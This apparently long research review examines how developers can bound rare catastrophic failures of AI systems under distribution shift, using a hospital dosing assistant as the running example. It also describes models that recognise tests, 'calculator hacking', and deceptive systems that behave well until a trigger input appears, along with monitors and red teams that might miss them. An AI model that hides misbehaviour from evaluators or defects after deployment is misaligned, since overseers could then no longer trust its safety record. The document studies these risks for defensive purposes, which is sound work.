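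The method has a different weakness when two distributions are very far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that it typically works well if the KL divergence is below about 20, but is often severely inaccurate for much larger gaps. In a simple one-dimensional example, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The paper proposes replacing the one easy classification problem with a series of harder ones. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this creates another distribution shift, because those classifiers are trained on one set of distributions and then used to estimate ratios for inputs from another. The KL divergence between two hospital wards would be well below 20, so the hospital doesn't have this problem, but its classifier could still be wrong about a fatal prescription while being accurate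 on nearly all the others.

### How long a new kind of input stays hidden

Suppose a new drug makes up a share s of the new ward's prescriptions. The drug first appears after 1/s prescriptions on average, and by the rule of three it takes about 3/s prescriptions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. No analysis of the prescriptions can reduce the number needed, because a sample without the drug looks the same as a sample from a ward that never uses it.

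The hospital needs about 30,000 prescriptions to be 95% sure of seeing a drug that makes up one in 10,000 of them. A total risk of 10⁻⁷ requires new drugs to make up less than one prescription in ten million, and showing this with the same confidence takes about 30 million prescriptions with no new drug among them. Finding every new drug takes much longer than finding the first. If there are 100 new drugs, each with a share of one in a million, the first appears after about 10,000 prescriptions on average and the last after about five million.

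If the hospital collects these prescriptions before the assistant moves, the only downside is the delay. Collecting them afterwards is riskier, because the first prescription for the new drug may kill a patient unless the assistant can recognize a single unfamiliar input and hold back.

### Testing whether two distributions are close

Developers could settle for less than a ratio for every input and ask only whether the two distributions are close overall. A closeness test should accept if they are identical and reject if their ℓ₁ distance, which is twice the total variation distance, is at least ε. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that with N possible inputs the best test needs a number of samples proportional to

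max{N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), N^(1/2)/ε²}

The N^(2/3) comes from a lower bound by Valiant, which *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) explains. The bound considers two distributions that share about N^(2/3) fairly common inputs, which make up half of each. The other half of each consists of very rare inputs that appear in only one of the distributions. With far fewer than N^(2/3) draws from each, even most of the common inputs appear at most once. An input found in only one sample could then be a common one that the other sample happened to miss, or a rare one that the other distribution doesn't contain. No algorithm can reliably tell this case from one in which both samples come from the same distribution.

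A stock of 1,000 medicines contains 499,500 pairs. Ignoring constant factors, detecting a total variation distance of 1 percent between the exploration and deployment distributions over these pairs takes about 1.8 million samples. Keeping the assistant's risk below 10⁻⁷ requires a distance below 9 × 10⁻⁸, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ samples to detect. Testing is impractical on larger domains without further assumptions. If a patient's record has 100 yes-or-no fields, detecting even a distance of 50 percent takes about 10²⁰ samples.

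Extra confidence requires comparatively few additional samples. The formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) implies that, for the pairs of medicines, cutting the chance of a wrong answer from 5 percent to one in a million only about doubles the number of samples needed.

These are worst-case results, and real prescriptions have structure that a test could exploit. For example, if the wards differ only in their patients' average age, a few hundred records may be enough to detect the difference. But the hospital would first have to know that nothing else differs.

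### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Even a perfect comparison of inputs would not show which actions are safe on them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that get labelled examples from one distribution and only unlabelled examples from the other. In a hospital version of their main construction, every dose in the old ward is an odd number of milligrams, and all of them are safe. Every dose in the new ward is an even number. Any test that counts doses within a range would give almost the same result for both wards, because every range contains about as many odd numbers as even ones.

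The even doses could all be safe or all be lethal, and the learner's data would be the same in both cases. Whatever it predicts, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every learner and any number of examples, some set of correct answers leads to an error rate of at least one half with probability at least one half. This holds even though the correct answer for any given dose is the same in both wards. Giving each missing dose a tiny probability doesn't change the outcome, so the result doesn't depend on a complete lack of overlap.

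Most people would assume that 2 milligrams is probably safe if 1 and 3 are. The theory expresses this assumption about the correct answers through λ, the lowest combined error that any available classifier achieves in the two settings. Learning is possible if λ is small and the inputs in the two settings are close by a measure suited to those classifiers. Ben-David and colleagues show that neither condition is enough alone, even if the correct answers are the same in both settings.

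They also show that importance weighting can backfire. In one of their examples, the available rules are simple cut-offs, and all the deployment inputs lie in a small region at one end of the training data. If the correct answers in that region stay the same in deployment, ordinary training gets every deployment input wrong, while weighting makes the error approach zero. If the correct answers are reversed, as when a manufacturer changes the strength of a tablet, ordinary training gets everything right and weighting gets nearly everything wrong. The learner cannot tell which case it is in.

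*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total number of examples needed still grows without limit as the domain grows, even under the stronger assumption that a small known class contains a perfect rule for deployment. It also shows that in some settings most of these examples can be unlabelled, which makes them much easier to collect.

### Learners that certify or refuse

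If a learner can't always succeed, it could at least refuse when it isn't sure. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made this idea precise. A learner in their model (TDS learning, for short) receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. It then either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

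- **Soundness:** if it accepts, the classifier's error in deployment is at most ε.
- **Completeness:** if the two distributions of inputs are identical, it accepts.

The deployment distribution can be anything. The learner only needs to measure the part of the difference between the exploration and deployment distributions that could affect its answers.

One of their results is about halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A hospital might score each prescription on dose, age and kidney function, and call it dangerous above a certain total. If the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and some halfspace is correct in both training and deployment, a TDS learner can run in time d^O(log(1/ε)).

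If the training data contain both safe and dangerous examples, the algorithm estimates the weights very precisely. Only inputs near the boundary are then in doubt, and the algorithm accepts if few deployment inputs fall there. If every training example is safe, the algorithm can't estimate the weights, so it checks whether the averages of the features and of their products are about the same in the training and deployment samples. If they are, any halfspace that labels almost all training inputs "safe" also labels almost all deployment inputs "safe", so the algorithm can answer "safe" every time.

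The second case is the relevant one for rare catastrophes, where ε is the allowed death rate. With 20 features and the hidden constant in the exponent set to one, the running time is about a million steps for ε = 1 percent and about 10²⁴ for ε = 10⁻⁸. For some other classes of rules, certifying takes much longer than learning. One such class is monotone rules, in which raising a feature can never change the answer from "dangerous" to "safe". Without distribution shift, known algorithms learn these rules in time that grows roughly like 2^√d when ε is fixed, but Klivans and colleagues prove that any TDS learner needs time exponential in d itself.

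A TDS learner may also reject a harmless shift, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the two distributions are identical. For the hospital, a rejection means the assistant stays in the old ward, which is inconvenient but safe. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm for a tolerant version of the model, in which the learner must also accept small shifts.

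The 2023 result relies on the training inputs following a known kind of distribution. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show that without such an assumption, TDS learning is as hard as learning to reject individual inputs. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces would then also solve a problem open for decades. The difficulty disappears if the learner can ask for the correct label of any input in the support of the training distribution before it sees the deployment data. This was unexpected because a 2025 result showed that such questions don't help in a related model without distribution shift. An exploration phase with a good simulator allows these questions, but not about a drug outside the support of p.

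If no available rule is perfect in both settings, the guarantee again depends on λ. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, separates what a learner can check from what it has to assume. For a classifier h, his benchmark is the largest value, over all rules f in the class, of

(how often h and f disagree on deployment inputs) − (f's error in training)

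A learner can estimate this from the data it has. The error of h in deployment is at most its disagreement with f there plus f's error there. If f is the rule with the lowest combined error, then h's deployment error is at most the benchmark plus λ. Earlier guarantees also included a term for the best rule's training error. Stavropoulos notes that λ generally cannot be estimated without labels from deployment. If the tablets in the new ward are twice as strong, λ may be large, and no sample of unlabelled prescriptions would show it.

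### Monitoring after release

Labels do arrive after release, because the hospital finds out which patients were harmed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that uses these labels. It responds only if the system's average loss, or risk, rises by more than a chosen tolerance, so it ignores harmless shifts. The developers use exploration data to calculate an upper confidence bound on the old risk. In deployment, they update a lower confidence bound on the current risk after each outcome. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

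Running an ordinary statistical test after every patient would eventually produce a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ. Their method assumes nothing about the kind of shift and allows the distribution to keep drifting. It would therefore also respond to the stronger tablets, unlike the tests on unlabelled data.

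But the alarm can only respond to deaths that have already happened. Suppose the promised death rate is 10⁻⁸ and the true rate in the new ward is 10⁻⁷. The first death comes after ten million prescriptions on average. The promised rate would also produce at least one death in that many prescriptions about 10 percent of the time, so an alarm with a 5 percent false alarm rate would typically have to wait for a second death. If the true rate is 10⁻⁵, one death is enough, and it comes after about 100,000 prescriptions on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds the same pattern in general: more harmful shifts are detected sooner. That is useful for a spam filter, but even the shortest possible delay is too long for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

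Later work tries to use fewer true labels or to detect failures sooner. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few true labels with many predicted ones. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to AI agents as they run. At each step, a classifier estimates the density ratio between failed and successful runs from the scores so far, and the test raises an alarm if the ratio gets too high. A few hundred past runs were enough to control false alarms and to detect failures better than alternative methods.

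An alarm of this kind could stop an agent before it does harm, but it must learn from examples of failure, which an exploration phase can supply safely. The hospital could count the dangerous doses that pharmacists catch before they reach a patient. This count gives warning only if near misses become more common before deaths do. A new drug that no pharmacist recognizes as dangerous could kill a patient without any near misses first.

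### Replaying real conversations

The conversations people had with the previous model give developers of language models a large sample from something close to p\*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI could use these conversations to predict how a new model would behave. The researchers took conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates of misbehavior.

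When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because they caused trouble before, were correct 54 percent of the time on the same categories. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a simple forecast of no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories, and did not beat it on average.

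The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo conversations from its own release. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulator and the real product. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the change in what users wrote between these releases was a fairly minor problem, at least for misbehavior common enough to measure.

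Replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to the news site Transformer, the model so often showed awareness of being tested that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehavior in its tests substantial evidence either way.

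Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks, and letting an unreleased model use the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had no extra information, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. OpenAI later ran such a simulation for Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, and the model never tried to get around a safeguard that reviews its actions. By the rule of three, this result is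 still compatible with a rate as high as one attempt in 18,000 tasks.

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, but the estimates are still accurate enough to be useful for common failures.

Replay is limited because the user's messages were written in response to the old model. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) points out that once users adapt to a system, the system becomes part of what generates the data. People who trust a new model more may ask it for things they never asked the old one for. Williams and colleagues replayed only one reply at a time, although in early experiments they found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns.

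Simulation is also unlikely to catch rare failures. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, and OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for that selection, much as Carey and Taylor's learner does with importance weights. They warn that even this would not be enough if a new model can do things that the old conversations give it no chance to try.

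## Does searching for catastrophic inputs close the gap?

Old conversations contain only what people have already asked, so developers also deliberately search for dangerous inputs. If a strong search finds no input that makes the system fail, they hope that deployment won't contain one either. Such a search could protect against distribution shift, because a safe input stays safe however common it becomes.

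### Searching every possible input

The exhaustive search that Christiano described in 2016 runs the agent in every possible environment before each real episode. If the oracle judges a transcript catastrophic, the developers add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. The agent acts in the real world only after a full search finds no catastrophic transcripts.

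This process ends if the agent is a competent learner. Christiano assumes that some policy never causes a catastrophe and never earns a reward below zero. Each catastrophic transcript therefore puts the agent at least one point further behind that policy. Suppose the agent's regret after n episodes is at most 20√n. After n catastrophes in a row, its regret is at least n, so n is at most 20√n and therefore at most 400. Real episodes can allow more catastrophes in the search, because the agent's regret falls when it earns more than the safe policy in one of them.

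A few hundred repetitions would be manageable, but each search is enormous. If a patient's record has 100 yes-or-no fields, there are about 10³⁰ possible records, and a simulator that handled a million per second would need 40 quadrillion years to try them all. Treatment over several days makes the search even larger, since each extra day of a blood test with ten possible results multiplies the number of cases by ten.

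Christiano therefore replaces the search with a game. An adversary plays the part of the environment and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. A win gives the adversary +1 and the agent −1, and both learn from it. A loss gives the adversary −1. Once the adversary has lost a fixed number of games in a row, the agent goes on to a real episode. This form of adversarial training relies on the adversary being so good that if it can't cause a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. Christiano saw serious problems with the approach and did not think it could work on its own.

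If the adversary keeps losing, the agent may be safe or the adversary may just be weak. It is also hard for the adversary to improve once the agent fails only once in a million games, because it gets the same −1 almost every time and has almost nothing to learn from.

### A red team as a distribution

A red team is a group of people or programs that try to make a system fail. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating the team as a probability distribution D over inputs. The system's catastrophe probability under D, written P_D, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. By the rule of three, if n independent attempts all fail, P_D is probably below 3/n. Training on the team's successes can lower P_D further.

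None of this is yet about deployment. To get from P_D to the catastrophe probability P\* under the actual deployment distribution, split the dangerous inputs into those the team can produce and those it can't:

P\* ≤ r P_D + s

Here r is the largest value of p\*(x)/D(x) among the dangerous inputs that the team can produce, and s is the share of deployment inputs that are dangerous but that the team can't produce. This bound resembles the earlier one for inputs outside the support, but harmless inputs don't count towards r, so the team can ignore ordinary prescriptions. If every dangerous prescription is at least 1,000 times as common among the team's attempts as in the new ward, r is at most 0.001, and 3,000 failed attempts limit P\* to one in a million. Random testing would need three million prescriptions for the same result.

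However, the developers can't measure r or s, because both depend on dangerous inputs that nobody has found. They have to trust that the team covers those inputs, much as Carey and Taylor's learner has to trust its guess at q.

### Finding failures faster

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues showed how to train an adversary even when the agent under test very rarely fails, by using records of earlier, weaker versions of that agent. These versions fail much more, often in related ways, so a neural network can learn from their records which starting conditions are dangerous. The adversary then draws many starting conditions at random and runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

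They tested this on the simulated humanoid and on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall. The table gives the median number of episodes until the first failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find a failure of the humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
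| Estimate the car's failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid's failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The savings are much larger for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate. To find one failure as fast as possible, an adversary should keep trying the most dangerous input. Estimating the rate requires wider sampling because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure. The best choice is to draw each input x in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where f(x) is the chance of failure on x, and then correct the estimate with importance weights. For example, if one input always causes a failure and another, equally common input does so once in a hundred tries, the second should get a tenth as many tests as the first. An adversary built purely for speed would never try the second input, so if it found no failures after the agent had learned to handle the first, that would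 be no evidence about the second.

A simpler adversary in the same study reran the starting positions that had made the agent fail during training. It often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent. That agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

The predictor also helped in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. By the end of random testing, 36 had never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The predictor's estimates led to a version that was more than three times as reliable.

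This approach assumes that the final agent's failures resemble those of its weaker versions. It also doesn't address distribution shift, because Uesato and colleagues let the adversary use only inputs from the distribution on which the agent had trained. Their method measures risk under p much more efficiently, but it cannot find an input that p leaves out.

### Training on the failures

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Redwood Research had people search without that restriction. They used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model continued a short story excerpt by one sentence, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier failed if it let an injury through.

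They began with about 166,000 labelled examples and then ran three rounds of attacks, retraining the classifier on the results:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' successes.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

After this training, the average time a contractor with the tool took to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. In one small sample, the worst failure only implied that a girl's father had died, by having her meet him in the afterlife.

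Doubling the time it takes to find a failure helps little against a determined attacker, who could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. That time also depends on who is searching. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently. A developer who relied on the contractors' results would have underestimated what other people could find.

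Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. Among 100,033 random examples, 2,447 contained injuries, and each version of the classifier missed two or three of these. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training did not affect ordinary performance, but with so few misses, a large change could go undetected. With two misses, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.3 percent.

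### How much does a failed search show?

Suppose the hospital's red team tries 10,000 times to get a lethal dose from the dosing assistant and fails every time. Three kinds of prescription could be dangerous in the new ward. The first involves an interaction that the team knows about and tests often. The second involves an obscure interaction that the team only comes across by accident. The third involves the new drug, which nobody on the team has heard of.

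| Prescription | Share of the team's attempts | Share in the new ward | Chance that the team never tries it | Deaths per 100 million prescriptions if the assistant gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known interaction | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | practically zero | 1,000 |
| Obscure interaction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90 percent | 100 |
| New drug | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 percent | 10,000 |

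Suppose the hospital initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance, separately for each kind, that the assistant gets it wrong, and so expects 1,110 deaths per 100 million prescriptions. Because the search found no mistakes, it practically rules out one on the known interaction. But it lowers the probability for the obscure interaction only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, and it doesn't change the probability for the new drug at all. After 10,000 expert attacks, the hospital still expects about 1,009 deaths, only 9 percent fewer than before.

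Replaying 10,000 random prescriptions from the new ward would have been more useful here, because they are drawn from p\* itself. Such a sample has a 63 percent chance of including the new drug, and if the assistant made no lethal mistake on the sample, the expected number of deaths would fall to about 494.

The red team would do best if it knew what the ward prescribes. If it spent one attempt in a hundred on the new drug and found no catastrophic inputs, we would still expect about nine deaths. If it worked a hundred times faster but didn't know about the drug, we would expect 1,000.

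### Forecasting from near misses

A search that finds no failure may still find inputs that come close. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal almost every time and dangerous instructions once in a million tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability. Developers can often calculate it from the model's word probabilities, even if no harmful answer has appeared.

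The forecast extrapolates from the most dangerous questions in a small sample. A question's elicitation probability is the chance that it gets a harmful answer, and Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that −ln Q(n) often shrinks as a power of n. For example, if Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴, each tenfold increase in n halves the exponent, so Q(10,000) is 10⁻² and Q(100,000) is 10⁻¹. A test of 1,000 questions might therefore show no failures, while the forecast based on it is that a deployment with 100,000 questions will include one that gets a harmful answer a tenth of the time.

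Jones and colleagues tested this method mostly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings of this test, the method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample. This improvement matters because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. But the forecast uses only the ten highest values in the sample, and they never checked it on a deployment more than a thousand times as large as the sample.

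They also assumed that test questions and deployment questions come from the same distribution. The method therefore accounts for the length of deployment but not for distribution shift, which they left for later work. The method also needs near misses, which the plain arm does not provide. The plain arm's risk on any prescription is either zero or one, so a thousand safe prescriptions would give no hint that the interaction exists.

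Optimizing directly for failures, as a red team does, relies on different assumptions. Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss common ones by attacking in the wrong place.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate a failure rate that is too low to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton used three small language models with one to four layers, and eight simple distributions of random text, such as strings of Spanish words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They took about four billion random samples per distribution to find tokens for which the true probability of this event was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then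 used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

Two of the methods searched for inputs that produced the target token and corrected for the search with importance weights. The other two used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, to extrapolate from ordinary cases to extreme ones. The better of these splits each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, treats the two as independent, and combines every first part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial samples. A hospital could similarly estimate how many patients are both very old and very light by pairing every recorded age with every recorded weight, but the estimate would be too low if old people tend to be light.

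Both search methods beat both activation methods, and the weaker activation method was barely better than guessing a constant. But the search methods often found no example of a rare token and estimated its probability as zero. The scoring rule doesn't work with zeros, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

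*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeats the comparison on the same models with a score that accepts zeros, and adds a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and raises the threshold for the next step.

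This time the activation methods did better, but which one did best depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was best on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older activation method was best because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes would probably choose the older method and accept some false alarms. The new method's worst underestimates came from its approximation of the activation distribution, which was least accurate at the extremes.

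Another approach works with full answers from larger models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to create a less safe version, sample harmful answers from it, and reweight them to match the original model's probabilities. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. At that rate, only about one in 20 sets of 500 random samples from the original model would contain a harmful answer. Each estimate is for one given question, so it doesn't depend on knowing p\*, but it also can't reveal which questions people will ask.

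### Estimating risk without finding a bad input

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants estimates that don't require anyone to find a catastrophic input. Wu and Hilton show that this is clearly possible in an example using SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into 256 seemingly random bits. If a system causes a catastrophe only when the SHA-256 output for its input equals one particular string, no feasible search would find such an input. But treating the bits as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

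The Center is especially concerned with a system that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested and plans to cause harm later. Suppose such a system mistakes a test for real use once in a trillion times. A red team with a million attempts would have a one-in-a-million chance of catching it. But a harmless system would almost never carry out something as complicated as a catastrophic plan by accident, so its probability of doing so might be 10⁻⁴⁰. An estimate of either probability could be wrong by a factor of a billion and still distinguish the two systems.

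To get such estimates, the Center proposed following the distribution of activations through the network layer by layer. It described two serious flaws in this plan, one of which is that the approximation loses track of how layers depend on each other. For example, if a network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two match, they always will. A method that ignores this dependence would treat them as two independent coin tosses and estimate a 50 percent chance of a match. The Center admitted in 2024 that its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu report somewhat more encouraging results and describe other work from 2026 in which estimates made without sampling could beat random sampling on networks with random weights. Neither result involves a large trained model or a realistic catastrophe.

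Every estimate also depends on a detector that recognizes catastrophic actions. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, give it more time, and let it question the stronger system. If the stronger system can identify a harmful action that the detector has no chance of recognizing, the stronger system could be dangerous even while its estimated risk stays near zero.

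### Choosing the distribution to estimate on

Even a perfect estimate holds only for the distribution D that the developers chose, and the Center acknowledges that such an estimate might be highly uninformative about what happens in practice. One remedy it suggests is adding noise to the training inputs so that D covers more cases. For example, if a hospital record has 100 yes-or-no fields, developers could flip each field with a probability of 1 percent. A dangerous record that differs from an ordinary one in three fields would then appear about four times in ten million noisy copies of the ordinary record. A dangerous record that differs in 20 fields would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰, too low for any search to find it, though an estimate could in principle include it.

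With enough noise, every possible record becomes equally likely, so D includes any catastrophic input that exists. This removes the support problem but makes the density ratio enormous. Each record has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ under D. If a single fatal record can make up one prescription in 10,000 in the new ward, r is 10²⁶. To keep P\* below 10⁻⁷, the hospital would have to show that P_D is below 10⁻³³. That is less than the probability of one record, so the hospital would have to prove that no fatal record exists. The Center claims only that lowering the risk on random inputs might still make the system safer in practice.

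It also suggests using AI systems to modify training inputs or write new, realistic dangerous ones. Such a program turns random numbers into inputs, so it also defines a distribution. Developers could then estimate the chance that the program ever produces a catastrophic input, instead of running it many times and hoping to see one. For the dosing assistant, a program that invents plausible new drugs would have some probability of producing the real one, even though nobody at the hospital has heard of it.

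Searching would still miss some inputs. The Center imagines a deceptive system that waits for an input that it expects to meet but the red team can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone will probably solve later. Such a system could wait for the two prime factors of a published 2,048-bit number, which it can check by multiplying. A random guess at one of the factors would be right less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts, but anyone could type in the factors after somebody publishes them.

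Adding noise or generating more inputs would not help, because the system has information about p\* that the developers lack. The Center hopes to solve this by including in the estimate all the information the system has about its future inputs. That would require extracting information that a system has but does not report, which is itself an open research problem.

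## What can be guaranteed when deployment inputs are unknown or chosen by an adversary?

Red teams, replayed conversations and importance weights all start from a guess about which inputs a system will meet. Some guarantees don't need that guess. They hold even when an adversary chooses the risks, or cover the worst distribution in some set, or come from testing a policy against requirements drawn from a large collection. All of them require other knowledge, which for the dosing assistant can be as hard to get as p\*.

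### An adversary that chooses the risks

Carey and Taylor's sequel assumes neither a fixed distribution nor a sharp separation between exploration and deployment. The learner has K arms and acts for T steps. Each step goes as follows.

1. The learner announces how likely it is to pick each arm, and how likely it is to explore if it picks that arm.
2. The adversary responds by setting every arm's reward Rₜ(i), between 0 and 1, and its catastrophic risk Cₜ(i).
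3. The learner draws an arm and tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to explore or deploy.

At each step, the learner either explores, which reveals the arm's reward and risk but earns nothing, or deploys, which earns the payoff but reveals nothing. In the hospital, exploring could mean that a reviewer judges the assistant's dose while a doctor writes the real prescription. Regret compares the learner's deployed payoff with what the best single arm would have earned over all T steps, so too much exploration counts against the learner.

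As in the first model, a cap keeps the penalty for catastrophes manageable:

Sₜ(i) = Rₜ(i) − min{Cₜ(i)/τ, z}

The cap z is at least 1. Ideally the learner would explore with probability

vₜ(i) = min{Cₜ(i)/(zτ), 1}

It doesn't know this number, but Carey and Taylor assume that it has an overestimate, v̂ₜ(i). It explores with probability

eₜ(i) = min{max{v̂ₜ(i), γ}, 1}

where γ is a small base rate that applies even when nothing looks dangerous.

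This rule limits the risk of every deployed step. If the chosen arm's risk is zτ or more, v is 1, the overestimate is at least 1, and the learner is certain to explore. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and z = 10, it never deploys an arm whose risk on that step is 10⁻⁷ or higher. If the risk C is smaller, the coin makes the learner deploy the arm with probability at most 1 − C/(zτ), so the chance of a real catastrophe on that step is at most C(1 − C/(zτ)). This bound is largest when C is half of zτ, where it equals zτ/4, or one in 40 million.

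The plain arm's risk on the dangerous interaction is 1, so its dose always goes to a reviewer. This holds whether the interaction occurs in one prescription in a million or in half of them. The learner needs neither p nor a density ratio. The model also covers the stronger tablets.

The learner sees an arm's payoff only when it explores, so it corrects for the steps it missed:

Ŝₜ(i) = Fₜ [Rₜ(i) − min{Cₜ(i)/τ, z}] / eₜ(i)

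Here i is the chosen arm, and Fₜ is 1 if the learner explores and 0 if it deploys. If the learner explores one time in ten, it counts each observation ten times, which makes its estimates correct on average. It passes these estimates to Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that chooses arms at random, giving higher probability to those with high estimated payoffs, so that an adversary can't predict its next choice.

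### How much exploration the adversary forces

Carey and Taylor again assume that one arm never has any risk, so that arm's capped payoffs add up to at least zero. The learner's rewards add up to at most T, so if its total capped payoff is at most G below the best arm's, its penalties add up to at most T + G. Each penalty is exactly z times v, so the values of v add up to at most (T + G)/z. If the overestimates add up to at most H times the sum of the true values, the number of exploration steps is at most roughly HT/z + γT.

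A higher cap and a lower base rate both reduce exploration, but they also make the estimates more erratic. Ŝ can be as low as −z/γ, and the regret of Exp3 grows like (z/γ)√T. Setting z = T^(1/6) and γ = T^(−1/6) makes T/z, γT and (z/γ)√T all equal to T^(5/6), so regret and exploration both grow like T^(5/6), with no dependence on τ.

The average regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but very slowly. With two arms, H = 2 and a 1 percent chance of failure, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 5 trillion steps, and more than 100 billion of those steps may be exploration. The first model needed 13 million draws per arm. Carey and Taylor called their result a proof of concept and hoped to bring the growth of total regret closer to T^(2/3). At that rate, with equally large constants, average regret would fall below 0.1 after about two million steps.

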